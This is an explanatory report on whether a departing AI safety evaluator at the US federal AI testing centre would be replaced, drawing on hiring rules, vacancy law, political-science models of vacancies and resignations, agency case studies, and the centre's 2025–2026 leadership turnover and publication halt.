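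This makes the government more likely to hire someone who knows about AI. It does less to make another safety evaluator likely, because Kupor wants the reserved jobs mainly to modernise how agencies deliver services, and an agency could do that by hiring engineers to automate its paperwork. Two of his government-wide targets may also affect who succeeds the specialist. At least 60% of new external hires in the competitive service should come from shared lists of candidates, and at least a third of all external hires should be early in their careers. A recent graduate from a shared list might write evaluation software very well, but would probably lack the experience to decide which biological capabilities to test for.

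### What Schedule Policy/Career changes

Schedule Policy/Career makes it easier for the government to remove certain career officials, but it does not freeze or abolish their posts. OPM (2026) issued the final rule, which took effect on 9 March 2026, and on 3 June Trump signed Executive Order 14410 to move the first positions into the schedule. The rule, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), covers career posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". People in these posts lose the procedural protections that most career staff have when an agency wants to dismiss them for poor performance or misconduct.

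The order probably does not cover the specialist. Its appendix, in the White House's *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), lists four position descriptions at NIST, all for policy advisers or their supervisors and none with a technical title. FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career* reports that roughly 97% of the transferred positions across the government are at GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale, or above. An agency head can ask OPM to recommend more posts to the President, so the list could grow. An evaluator who spends most of her time drafting policy is more likely to be covered than one who runs tests.

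If one of NIST's policy advisers resigns, the agency must still choose a successor on merit, not political affiliation. But the successor will know that leaders can dismiss them more easily, and may be slower to report an unwelcome finding. The White House defends making dismissal easier by pointing out that barely two-fifths of federal supervisors believe they could remove a subordinate for serious misconduct. The Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies the federal workforce, replies in *Schedule Policy/Career extends beyond policy roles* that research on public employees finds no improvement in performance from at-will employment and a higher risk of politicised firings.

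The partnership also counted at least 288 personnel positions and 342 budget and finance positions among the more than 4,800 that the order moved. A department's personnel and budget officers help decide whether a manager's request to refill a post is considered fairly. If leaders can dismiss those officers at will, the officers may be less willing to argue for filling a post that the leaders would rather leave empty. This indirect effect is plausible, but the partnership's count does not show that it has happened.

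The rule and the order remained in force after the June transfers, but opponents are challenging them in court. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on 24 June, argues that the new category strips career employees of protections that Congress required. A ruling for the plaintiffs could restore those protections, but it would not affect the hiring committees, which are based on a different order.

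### How long an acting official can stay

The Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 governs temporary service in most executive-branch posts that need a presidential appointment and Senate confirmation. When the holder dies, resigns or otherwise cannot do the job, the "first assistant", usually the deputy, takes over by default. The President may instead choose another Senate-confirmed official, or a senior employee who worked at the agency for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy.

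An acting official can generally serve for 210 days from the start of the vacancy. The limit is about 300 days if the post was vacant when a new president took office or became vacant in the following 60 days. The acting official can also serve while the Senate considers a nomination. If the Senate rejects or returns a first or second nomination, or the President withdraws it, the acting official can serve for another 210 days.

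No one has to fill the post when the 210-day limit runs out. The office becomes formally vacant, and only the head of the agency can perform the duties that the law assigns exclusively to that office. Other people can often carry out the remaining duties by delegation, without the acting title. A Senate-confirmed post can therefore go without a permanent holder for much longer than 210 days, as the directorship of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency did.

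The Act does not apply to posts that need no Senate confirmation. An agency can fill these temporarily under its own procedures, often by assigning an employee for a fixed period and renewing the assignment. The acting head does not lose powers after 210 days, so the agency's leaders feel less pressure to choose a permanent one. The directorship of the testing centre is such a post, so Raman can remain its acting head beyond that limit.

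NIST's leadership in June 2025 included both kinds of post. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that Craig Burkhardt was acting director and acting Under Secretary of Commerce, a position that requires Senate confirmation. Six other people were acting heads of units or functions such as finance, legal advice and the Communications Technology Laboratory, and the Act's limit did not apply to them. Several important posts can therefore be filled by acting officials at the same time, including posts whose holders would have to support a request to replace the specialist.

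### How often the government replaces people who leave

About 317,000 employees left the federal government in 2025 and about 68,000 joined it, according to the OPM figures in FEDmanager's *Federal Workforce Cuts Beating Administration Goals; Agencies to Review Senior Executive Staffing*. That is one hire for every 4.7 departures, or a replacement rate of about 21%, slightly below the 25% that the one-for-four ratio would have allowed. The rules encouraged agencies to replace people more often in exempt areas such as immigration enforcement. If agencies did so, the rate for everyone else was below 21%.

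Both totals are approximate. OPM at one point described the 317,000 as the number of people it expected to leave by the end of the year. GAO (2026) warned that its workforce counts may not match OPM's published data, partly because the two cover different periods.

For scientists, the number of departures is clearer than the number of replacements. *Science* reported in January 2026 that more than 10,000 people with doctorates in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health had left federal service. The Partnership for Public Service's *The Unraveling of Public Science* gives the total as 10,109 between December 2024 and the end of 2025. If agencies had replaced them at the government-wide rate, they would have hired about 2,200 people with similar doctorates. This is only an illustration, because scientists may have been replaced more or less often than other staff. OPM classifies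 most of the departures as voluntary, although the Partnership thinks fear of dismissal and disagreement with the administration drove many of them.

A more useful figure for the specialist would be the replacement rate for computer scientists at NIST, meaning the number hired in a year divided by the number who left. If 40 left and six joined, the rate would be 15%. OPM's personnel records classify employees by agency and occupation, so an analyst can calculate the same rate for data scientists or engineers. The rate should cover at least a year, because a successor who takes five months to arrive may be counted in a later period than the departure. It means little for a very small office. If four evaluators leave and one joins, the rate is 25%, but one more hire would double it.

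A department's average refill rate can be accurate and still be badly wrong for a single post. Suppose a department loses 100 people in a year and hires 25. Twenty of those who left worked in law enforcement, and the department replaces all of them. That leaves five hires for the other 80 vacancies, a rate of about 6%. If the secretary uses all five to replace AI evaluators, an evaluator's post is almost certain to be refilled and an economist's has no chance, although the department's average is still 25%.

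Hires also include people in newly created posts, who don't replace anyone. And 2025 was unusual because the government was trying to shrink its workforce and had offered employees deferred resignation, an arrangement under which they agreed to leave. OPM attributed more than 90% of the exits to voluntary programmes and natural attrition. An agency that encouraged hundreds of people to leave had little reason to replace them. It may react differently when an evaluator it wanted to keep resigns in late 2026.

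The specialist can use 21% as a rough starting point and adjust it for what she knows about her office. If there were a 21% chance that someone worth 60 units a year would promptly fill her post, and it would otherwise stay empty, the counterfactual value of staying would be about 87 units, compared with 55 under the three-in-four chance assumed earlier. To find out which estimate is closer for her post, she could ask her manager how many backfills the centre has requested since the committees began work, how many the committee approved, and how many of those people have started.

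## Why an administration leaves a post empty or picks a less expert successor

The specialist can improve on the 21% estimate if she knows what her leaders want from her post. Leaders who want less testing can leave it empty. Leaders who want the office to do different work need someone willing to make the change, who may know less about testing than she does. Leaders who want more testing need a competent person soon.

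Political scientists have studied these choices mainly for posts that require Senate confirmation. Their work explains why a president might prefer a vacancy, why an administration might not value expertise, and which officials leave when they disagree with a new president. This work applies only partly to a staff evaluator, whose post does not require confirmation.

### When a vacancy serves the president

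The political scientist Christina Kinane (2021) argued in *Control without Confirmation* that presidents use some vacancies deliberately. Most earlier research had treated vacancies as unplanned results of turnover, slow vetting or Senate obstruction. Kinane distinguished posts that nobody fills from posts held by acting officials, whom she called interim appointees.

A draft of the article, Kinane (2019), sets out the argument as a game between the president and the Senate. The president first either appoints an acting official or leaves the post empty, and then decides whether to nominate anyone. If he does, the Senate can confirm or refuse the nominee. If it refuses, the post stays as the president left it, so he controls what happens when the two sides disagree.

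A president's choice depends on how much the post can affect policy and on whether he wants its agency to do more or less. If he wants the agency to do less, an empty post can serve him better than a confirmed appointee, even when the Senate shares his aim. He avoids bargaining with the Senate, and nobody is there to start new work. In *how presidents use vacancies and temporary appointments to achieve policy priorities*, a summary of Kinane's article, Ramanathan explains that an empty post also gives watchdog groups and other interested parties less opportunity to pressure the agency.

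A president who wants an agency to do more needs somebody in the post. An acting official can start at once, and if the Senate opposes the president's plans, he can keep that person there without nominating anyone. Kinane also expected presidents to put acting officials in posts with little influence over policy, where the choice of person matters less.

Because the specialist's leaders do not need the Senate's consent to replace her, they can appoint someone who shares their views without the bargaining that makes a vacancy attractive to a president. But her post stays empty by default under the hiring order, so leaders who dislike her work can end it by doing nothing.

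### What the vacancy data show

To test the theory, Kinane recorded who held each Senate-confirmed post in the fifteen executive departments, leaving out ambassadors, US attorneys and US marshals. The published article covers 1977 to 2016. The draft covers 1977 to 2015 and contains 10,331 observations, each for one post in one year. Confirmed appointees held the post in 80.4% of these observations and acting officials in about 10.3%, while the post was empty in 9.2%.

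She inferred the president's aims from his budget requests. If he asked for less than an agency's average budget over the previous two years, she counted him as wanting to shrink it. If he asked for more than that average plus inflation, she counted him as wanting to expand it, and she treated anything in between as neutral. For example, if an agency had averaged $100 million and inflation was 3%, a president who requested $95 million would be counted as wanting to shrink it, and one who requested $110 million as wanting to expand it.

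She then classified posts by influence, rating agency heads, general counsels, inspectors general and assistant secretaries responsible for policy as high. The low group included posts concerned with internal management, public relations or research without policy recommendations. A post devoted only to measuring AI models would probably fall into the low group, although one whose findings determined how the government treated a model might not.

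Kinane used a statistical model to estimate the probability that a post would be empty or held by an acting official, holding the other variables at their averages. She ran it separately for the years before and after the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, which let acting officials serve much longer. Their limit had been 120 days since 1988 and 30 days before that.

| Type of post and president's aim | Empty, 1977–1997 | Acting official, 1977–1997 | Empty, 1998–2015 | Acting official, 1998–2015 |
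|---|---|---|---|---|
| High influence, agency to shrink | 13.9% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 9.0% |
| High influence, agency to grow | 9.6% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 9.8% |
| Low influence or neutral aim | 8.1% | 6.8% | 5.0% | 10.6% |

Before 1998, the results fit the theory. Influential posts were most likely to be empty in agencies that the president wanted to shrink, and the difference was too large to put down to chance. After 1998, those posts were the least likely to be empty. Presidents had become more willing to use acting officials even where they wanted an agency to do less. Ramanathan's explanation is that the longer time limits greatly reduced the drawbacks of acting appointments.

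Over the whole period, the estimated chance that a post was empty was 7.3% where the president wanted contraction and 6.3% where he wanted expansion, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evidence on acting officials was somewhat stronger. They held 8.3% of influential posts where the president wanted expansion and 7.3% where he wanted contraction, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The published article's abstract claims support for the prediction about acting officials but not for the one about empty posts.

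Kinane suggested two reasons for the weak result on empty posts. Some posts listed as empty may have had someone doing the job without the title of acting official. Presidents may also concentrate vacancies in certain departments, which an analysis of individual posts could miss. In a separate count by department, she found that presidents who wanted contraction did leave more influential posts empty.

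The stage of a president's term made a much bigger difference. A post had a 20.8% chance of being empty in an administration's first year, compared with 6.4% in later years. Whether the president's party controlled the Senate made almost no difference to the share of posts with confirmed appointees. A vacancy in a president's first year is poor evidence that he opposes the work, because he has hundreds of posts to fill at once. That explanation is less convincing for a vacancy that begins in late 2026, nearly two years into a term.

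A department's budget request is a crude measure of what a president wants for any one office within it. A president may cut a department's budget while wanting one of its offices to grow, and the specialist's centre is a tiny part of the Commerce Department. She could learn more from the administration's request for the centre itself, or from whether the department's staffing plan includes evaluators.

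A vacancy can also weaken a president's control of an agency. *Strategy and Consequences of the "Broken" Appointments Process*, a Vanderbilt University dissertation, used data on vacancies and agency goals under Presidents Obama and Trump. It found that agencies without Senate-confirmed leaders responded less to a new administration, but that presidents could readily control an agency through an acting official other than the default successor. A president who wants an agency to change direction therefore has reason to pick an acting head himself, though leaving the post empty serves him better if he mainly wants the agency to stop its work.

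### Why leaders may not want an expert

*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) presents a mathematical model in which an administration does not always prefer the most expert candidate, even though expertise helps an office achieve whatever its leaders want. Gailmard and Patty asked why anyone would learn a specialised government job when the knowledge is worth less elsewhere. Officials in their model are either "zealots", who care about policy, or "slackers", who care only about pay and effort.

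In the model, legislators decide how much freedom to give an official. She can then pay a cost to learn about conditions that affect the result of a policy. The outcome is the policy she chooses plus the effect of those conditions:

outcome = policy + conditions

Suppose the legislators want an outcome of 0, and conditions will push the result up or down by 3 with equal probability. If the official doesn't know which way conditions will push and must leave policy at 0, the outcome is 3 or −3, so the legislators always miss their target by 3. Suppose instead that the official is a zealot who wants an outcome of 1, learns the conditions and may move policy by up to 4 in either direction. She sets policy at −2 when conditions push up and at 4 when they push down. The outcome is 1 each time, which is exactly what she wants and only 1 away from the legislators' target.

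A zealot's reward for becoming an expert is the freedom to influence policy. A slacker would not value that freedom, and so would not make the effort to learn. This is why Gailmard and Patty's model has no equilibrium in which neutral experts carry out their superiors' wishes. It has only two kinds of equilibrium. In one, zealots become experts, receive more freedom and try to stay. In the other, officials get no freedom, nobody becomes an expert and everyone leaves after the first period.

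Legislators may prefer the version without experts if they disagree strongly enough with the officials. If the zealot wants an outcome of 10, she will set policy at the upper limit of 4 whatever she learns, and the outcome will be 7 or 1. The legislators then miss their target by an average of 4, compared with 3 if they gave her no freedom. Her knowledge doesn't help them because she never uses it to get closer to what they want.

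An administration that sees safety testing as an obstacle to industry might see the specialist as one too. It might expect her to use any freedom over the design of tests to look for dangers it would rather not publicise, and so prefer a less expert successor who follows instructions. The argument is weaker if the administration also wants reliable tests, for example to learn whether a foreign model could help with cyberattacks. It then needs someone who knows how to run them, which gives it a reason to tolerate some disagreement.

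The model also describes when an expert will stay. Let w be her pay outside government, r her government pay and c the cost of acquiring the expertise. Let q be the probability that her replacement would be a zealot too. An expert will stay if:

policy gain from staying ≥ (w − r) + q × c

The policy gain is how much better she expects policy to be, by her own standards, if she keeps the post with an expert's freedom than if she leaves it to an uninformed newcomer. In an invented example, the outside job is worth 40 units more than her government pay, and expertise costs 30. If q is 0.2, a policy gain of 46 is enough to keep her. If q is 0.5, the gain must reach 55 to guarantee, under the formula, that she stays.

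Experts are therefore less likely to stay when their successors would probably care about policy too. Gailmard and Patty compare expert administration to a public good among zealots, the officials who care about policy, since each can leave the work to the others. The argument from replaceability thus follows from officials' own incentives. But the model assumes that all zealots want the same policy. Gailmard and Patty note that an official has more reason to stay if her replacement would want something different, as might happen if a hostile administration chose the replacement.

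Officials in the model will also do more to become experts if they are more likely to keep their jobs, because they will have longer to use what they learn. Schedule Policy/Career could therefore discourage a new policy adviser from mastering the job even if leaders never dismiss anyone. The article includes no statistical test of this prediction or the wider model.

The model fits the specialist's knowledge of machine learning less well than her knowledge of the job itself. She could take her machine learning skills to an AI company or an outside evaluator, so she would have acquired them anyway. Her knowledge of classified threats, and of which officials act on which findings, is worth much less once she leaves. Gailmard and Patty's results hold as long as some of an official's expertise is specific to the job.

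Their model draws a replacement at random from the pool of possible officials, whereas real leaders can choose one for loyalty. *Fire At Will* (Alexander and Holloway, 2026) models an administration that could dismiss civil servants without cause and replace them with members of its own party. The paper compares this to the conditions that led the United States to protect civil servants' jobs about 150 years ago.

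### Who quits and who waits

Officials who leave also affect what an administration can do with their posts. In *Quitting in Protest* (2020), Cameron and de Figueiredo model an official who cares about policy and whose president may impose one she detests. If she stays, she has to help carry it out. The president carries it out even if she quits, but she then takes no part in it, which they call having "clean hands".

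She also thinks about the next presidential term, when a friendlier president might let her shape policy. In the model, she quits if the immediate loss from helping with the bad policy is greater than the expected value of still being in government later. Suppose the immediate loss is 10 units, and working for a friendly president would be worth 30. She stays if the chance of a friendly president is one in two, because waiting is then worth 15, but quits if it is one in four, because waiting is then worth 7.5.

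Cameron and de Figueiredo found that moderate opponents of the president are the most likely to leave, while more extreme ones may wait. Suppose the president moves policy from 0 to −2 on a line. A moderate official who wanted 1 is now three steps from her ideal instead of one, and an extreme official who wanted 5 is seven steps away instead of five. Both have lost two steps, but the extreme official has more to gain if a later president moves policy in her direction, so she has more reason to wait.

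This result assumes that each further step away from an official's preferred policy hurts equally. If later steps hurt more, the extreme official would lose more from the president's policy and might quit too. Under either assumption, officials weigh the present loss against future influence.

Waiting out a hostile president lowers the value of staying, because the official may do nothing useful until he leaves. In the model, she makes no effort to develop policies under him, since he would reject any that she preferred to the status quo. The specialist's position is better if her managers still let her run tests. If they have taken that work away, her post is worth less than it was, even if she hopes to resume the work under the next president, who will take office in January 2029. A term appointee with eight months left cannot wait that long.

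A president may accept the loss of such officials because it does him little harm. He gets his policy carried out whether they stay or go. Cameron and de Figueiredo found that the loss mainly hurts a later president from the other party, who inherits an agency without the people who would have helped. In their model, presidents gain from developing policy in the White House even though this drives officials away, and they gain most when the officials oppose them. As the parties alternate in power, agencies lose their moderate zealots and keep the extreme ones and the slackers.

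Cameron and de Figueiredo assume that a slacker replaces anyone who quits, so their model is not evidence that a real successor will be worse. They reason that if one zealot in an agency wants to leave, every other zealot with the same views will want to leave too. In practice, an agency might recruit a zealot who supports the president. They also assume that leaving ends an official's influence. *Quitting in Protest, but to Where?*, a paper scheduled for a conference in April 2026, suggests otherwise. It used LinkedIn data on federal employees during presidential transitions and found that policy-motivated officials left disproportionately for non-profits, where they continued to influence policy.

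Personnel records support the prediction that disagreement with a new president leads senior officials to leave. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2021), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, studied federal employees' careers from 1988 to 2011 and found that senior career officials left at higher rates after presidential elections, especially from agencies whose views differed from the new president's. They also found suggestive evidence that the resulting vacancies led lower-level executives to stay in the hope of promotion. If so, a senior official's departure may help keep the colleague who could replace her. A staff evaluator's resignation is less likely to have this effect because it opens no management post.

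The records show who left but not why. Mark Richardson (2019) used a survey of federal executives to study the reasons. Civil servants whose policy preferences differed from those of political appointees were more likely to see their agency as politicised. Those who saw it that way were more likely to leave and less likely to do things that build policy expertise. This fits both models, since officials who expect little influence have less reason to learn or to stay. But the survey cannot easily separate the effects of politicisation from those of the disagreement itself. An official who dislikes her leaders' policies may be quicker both to call the agency politicised and to look for another job.

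An administration can therefore end up with a less expert office without choosing a less expert candidate. Experts who disagree with it may leave, those who remain may stop learning, and good applicants who hear about this may go elsewhere. The specialist should ask who would apply for her post as well as whom her leaders would choose.

### What happened to some well-known posts

The cases below illustrate different outcomes but not how often each occurs. They are famous because something dramatic happened, whereas an agency that replaces one scientist with another rarely makes the news. Several of the officials also left involuntarily, because their superiors removed them or a presidency ended.

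Peter Marks, a cancer and blood specialist, had directed the Food and Drug Administration's centre for vaccines and other biological products since 2016. In March 2025 a health department official told him to resign or be dismissed. Marks wrote in his resignation letter that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Health Secretary, wanted "subservient confirmation of his misinformation and lies". On 6 May the agency's commissioner, Marty Makary, named Vinay Prasad, a critic of Marks's policy, to replace him.

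Prasad was also a cancer and blood specialist and had been a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. He had written widely about weak evidence for drug approvals and had criticised the agency's decisions on COVID-19 vaccines under Marks. He had far less experience than Marks of running a regulator, but he knew a great deal about clinical trials, so "less expert" would be a poor description of him. The leaders chose someone who disagreed with his predecessor about which decisions the evidence supported.

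Within two weeks of Prasad's appointment, he and Makary announced that the agency would generally expect new randomised trials before approving COVID-19 vaccines for healthy people under 65. Whether Prasad was worth more or less than Marks depends on whether one thinks those trials would protect patients or needlessly keep vaccines from them. An official who fears a successor with opposing views is making a similar judgement, and should check that her own policy was right before assigning the successor a negative value.

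Prasad, the new appointee, left at the end of July 2025 after a dispute over a gene therapy and attacks from conservative activists, then returned in less than two weeks. An official estimating the value of a hostile successor should therefore consider that the successor may not stay long.

John Holdren, a physicist, directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy until President Obama left office in January 2017. President Trump did not nominate a successor until the summer of 2018. The Senate confirmed Kelvin Droegemeier, a meteorologist from the University of Oklahoma, in January 2019, after the office had gone nearly two years without a confirmed director.

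In the meantime, Michael Kratsios effectively led the office from a more junior position. He had a degree in politics and had worked for the investor Peter Thiel. Kratsios could coordinate technology policy, but the president had no Senate-confirmed science adviser.

Trump's early budgets proposed large cuts to several science agencies, so the vacancy seems to fit Kinane's theory. But her data cover the fifteen departments, not White House offices. She also counted more than 20% of Senate-confirmed posts as empty in June 2018, so the science director's post was far from unusual. Neglect or difficulty finding a willing scientist could explain the delay as well as a deliberate strategy could. The president eventually chose a well-qualified scientist, so a long vacancy does not prove that the successor will be weak.

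After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the Obama administration set up a directorate for global health security and biodefence on the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and defence matters. Timothy Ziemer, a retired rear admiral who had run the government's malaria programme, led the directorate in early 2018. He left that May, when John Bolton, the new national security adviser, reorganised the staff. Bolton eliminated Ziemer's post by moving the work into a directorate that also dealt with weapons of mass destruction.

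The dispute over this decision became prominent in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. Beth Cameron, who had run the original directorate, argued in the Washington Post that closing it had weakened the government's ability to prepare for a pandemic. Tim Morrison, who had led the merged directorate, replied in the same newspaper that the work had continued and that combining overlapping teams had made it stronger.

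Both writers may have been partly right. After the merger, the staff could keep writing plans and holding meetings, but no senior director worked only on pandemics. Each writer also had an interest in defending the unit they had led. The pandemic could not settle the argument, because nobody could observe how the government would have responded with the old directorate in place. Judging what an office loses in a merger requires knowing which tasks the staff dropped and how much time senior people still gave to the rest.

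President Biden restored the directorate in January 2021, and Beth Cameron returned to lead it. A later administration can rebuild an abolished post, but here it took a change of president and more than two and a half years.

In late August 2025 the White House dismissed Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who had directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for less than a month. Several senior officials resigned in protest, including Debra Houry, the chief medical officer; Demetre Daskalakis, who led the centre responsible for immunisation; and Daniel Jernigan, who led the one for emerging infectious diseases.

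The administration made Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, acting director. He had worked as an investor and a health department official, and was neither a doctor nor a scientist. His Senate-confirmed post made him eligible to serve under the vacancies law. In November the administration appointed Ralph Abraham, a doctor and former congressman, as the agency's principal deputy director. Earlier that year, as Louisiana's surgeon general, Abraham had told the state's health department to stop promoting mass vaccination.

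Neither man took over a post that Houry, Daskalakis or Jernigan had left. O'Neill replaced an official whom the White House had removed, and Abraham's post had been open before the resignations. Their appointments are evidence of whom the administration wanted at the top of the agency, where it was choosing people to carry out its policy. They are weaker evidence about the centres below, where a deputy with similar training might take over and continue much of the work. The specialist's post is more junior still, so the choice of a new director matters to her mainly because that person may help decide whether her manager can fill her post if she resigns.

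## The directorship of the federal AI testing centre, 2025 to 2026

The specialist's own centre lost its director three times between February 2025 and July 2026. The Commerce Department chose a new director about fourteen months after the first departure. It had a successor ready after the second, but had still not announced one sixteen weeks after the third.

| Director | Time in post | How the person left | Relevant background | Time until the next director |
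|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | February 2024 to February 2025 | Left soon after the change of president | Law and economic policy | About 14 months |
| Collin Burns | Four days in April 2026 | Removed | AI research | None |
| Chris Fall | April to July 2026 | Resigned without giving a public reason | Managing research organisations | At least 16 weeks |
| Arvind Raman (acting) | Since July 2026 | Still in post in November 2026 | Mechanical engineering and university management | |

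### Fourteen months without an announced director

Kelly, the first director, left on 5 February 2025, sixteen days after President Trump took office. She was a lawyer who had advised President Biden on economic policy. During her year in the post, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). She announced her departure on LinkedIn and wrote that she was confident the institute's future was bright. Trump had already revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and nobody outside the administration knew what he planned for the institute.

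It is unclear who ran the unit after that, or with what title. Reports of her departure named no successor, and when the department picked Burns in April 2026, neither Mitchell nor MeriTalk mentioned anyone he was replacing. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* called Fall the third testing chief to leave in about a year, but named only Fall and Burns. The unnamed chief may have been Kelly, although she had left seventeen months earlier, or someone who led the office without a public announcement.

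The post above the director's was also filled temporarily. Axios (2025) reported that Craig Burkhardt, NIST's acting director, could serve only until about August 2025 under the vacancies law. NIST's next permanent director, Raman, took office on 30 June 2026.

Uncertainty about the centre's purpose can explain only the first part of the delay in choosing a director, because the administration settled that purpose fairly early. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a "pro-innovation, pro-science" centre (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). In the same month NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that the centre would be industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. The Commerce Department then took another ten months to choose a director.

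### Burns and the White House's objection

Burns was the only one of the four whose career had been in AI research. He had helped create MMLU and MATH, two tests that developers used for years to compare language models. NIST asks for similar experience when it advertises for senior evaluators, so the department had picked someone who could have judged the centre's tests himself.

The department's account of Burns's removal is compatible with the Washington Post's, which MeriTalk relayed. The department described when it changed its mind, and the Post attributed the change to White House objections to his work for Anthropic.

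Anthropic was then in a legal fight with the administration. It had told the Pentagon that the armed forces could not use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". Burns had listed his job at Anthropic on LinkedIn, with a start date of December 2024. If the Post is right, the officials who selected him either overlooked this or did not expect the White House to mind.

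Relatively few people have tested the most advanced models, and many of them have worked for a handful of companies. If the White House rejects anyone who has worked for one, the department has fewer experts to choose from. The specialist should consider this when estimating who might replace her. Her successor may attract less scrutiny than a director would, but the government could still reject a good evaluator because of a former employer.

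### Fall's three months and the search that followed

Fall had spent much of his career managing research for the government. He had also overseen national security and international affairs at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to MeriTalk.

While Fall was director, the centre took part in one of the administration's biggest AI decisions. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models because of concerns about their ability to mount cyberattacks, and it lifted them two to three weeks later. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described Fall as holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick negotiated abroad. Mitchell reported that Anthropic said the centre's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This account helped the company's case,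 and it was hard for outsiders to check because the centre had reportedly been told by then to stop publishing its findings.

But in July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, the White House named the Commerce Department as a participant, but not the centre. The administration was evidently willing to use the centre's testers in one dispute and then, a few weeks later, leave them out of a programme close to their expertise.

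Fall resigned on 20 July. Neither he nor the department gave a reason, and a spokesperson for the President declined to comment (Quartz, 2026). The department told CyberScoop that it was filling the vacancy. It also told Axios that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks and that it expected to announce a new director "in the coming weeks". On 9 November, Euronews' *US-AI-Sicherheitszentrum CAISSI* (2026) still described the centre as having no head.

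If the specialist's manager promises to replace her quickly, she should remember that the department made a similar promise in July about a much more visible post and had not kept it sixteen weeks later. The department may have meant it. Its candidates may have turned the job down, or the White House may have objected to another of them.

In the meantime, Raman leads both NIST and the centre. He is a mechanical engineer with no known record of testing AI models. As the permanent head of NIST, he can take the centre's case straight to the Commerce Secretary, which a junior acting director could not easily do. But he also has the rest of a large laboratory to run, so he probably has little time to question a test's design or argue for one evaluator's replacement.

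### The technical leaders under the first director

Kelly did not need to be an expert tester, because the institute had technical leaders under her. In April 2024 the Commerce Department announced the institute's wider leadership team, including Paul Christiano, who would design and conduct tests as head of AI safety. Elham Tabassi was already the chief technology officer.

The others had different skills. Adam Russell, the chief vision officer, was a social anthropologist who had run research programmes for the military and intelligence agencies. Mara Campbell, the acting chief operating officer, was a lawyer who had managed internal operations for 300 staff at another Commerce agency. Rob Reich worked with civil society groups and Mark Latonero with foreign governments.

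These people's departures are much harder to trace than the directors'. Christiano has returned to the Alignment Research Center, the research non-profit he founded, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Reich had come from Stanford on temporary leave. It is unclear when the others left or moved to different work, and whether anyone took over their duties. In November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentioned only that the centre had "experienced departures".

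Some of these jobs would be much easier to refill than others. The Commerce Department already employs experienced administrators, so it could probably find someone to do Campbell's work. Very few people have Christiano's experience of designing tests for advanced models. Burns came closer to having it than the other directors, and the administration removed him within days.

Even if the department filled Latonero's post, his successor might spend most of their time on work he was not hired to do. His job was to build partnerships with other governments and a global scientific network for AI safety. The tasks NIST now lists for the centre include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments and ensuring American dominance of international standards.

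Neither Kelly nor Fall was a specialist in testing, and Fall had more experience of managing scientists, so comparing them is little help in judging whether the centre lost expertise. Whether anyone now does Christiano's job as well as he did matters more, but that is not publicly known.

### The centre's work with and without a director

The centre kept working during the long vacancy. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation that found shortcomings and security risks in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In December, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*, it was looking for AI experts to help with seventeen tasks the administration's AI Action Plan had given it. It hoped to bring them in as federal employees, guest researchers and partners from non-profit organisations.

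The centre then published an evaluation of a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026. Fall had been selected only about a week earlier, so the staff must have done most of the work without him. By the time he resigned, the centre had also published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Kelly had secured access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. After it was renamed, the centre also signed testing agreements with three more American developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. On paper, the centre could then test models from more companies than under Kelly.

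Lists of agreements and reports do not show how good the tests were. NDTV noted that the centre had revealed little about how it evaluates language models. A weaker team could keep publishing at the same rate while missing dangers that Christiano would have caught. The centre also does some work it never publishes, so its public output could fall while its staff did as much testing for the rest of government.

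The centre's allocation is $10 million a year, which leaves little money to absorb the loss of staff. If an evaluator cost $300,000 a year (an invented figure), including computing and office costs, the allocation would pay for about 33 people. Losing two or three experienced testers from an office of that size could stop a line of work. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

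### The halt to publication

The centre reportedly stopped publishing while it had a permanent director. On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre because of national security concerns. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports that the centre was under orders to stop publishing its findings. He asked them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

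Fall resigned on 20 July, almost six weeks after the Journal's report, so the vacancy he left cannot have caused the halt. Budd's letter shows that at least one senator was asking about the missing reports in June. ABC News dates Congress's questions to August, which could wrongly suggest that the reports stopped because Fall had left.

One likely reason is that a civilian office would have been publishing results similar to those the administration was making secret. In an executive order on 2 June, Trump told the Treasury Secretary and the heads of two security agencies to create a classified process for measuring how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide when to share those assessments with developers and researchers. This explanation is weaker for reports on other subjects, because the classified process covers only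 cyber capabilities.

Budd agreed that the National Security Agency's expertise was valuable. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped American developers and businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. His letter is evidence that people other than the president's opponents objected to the halt.

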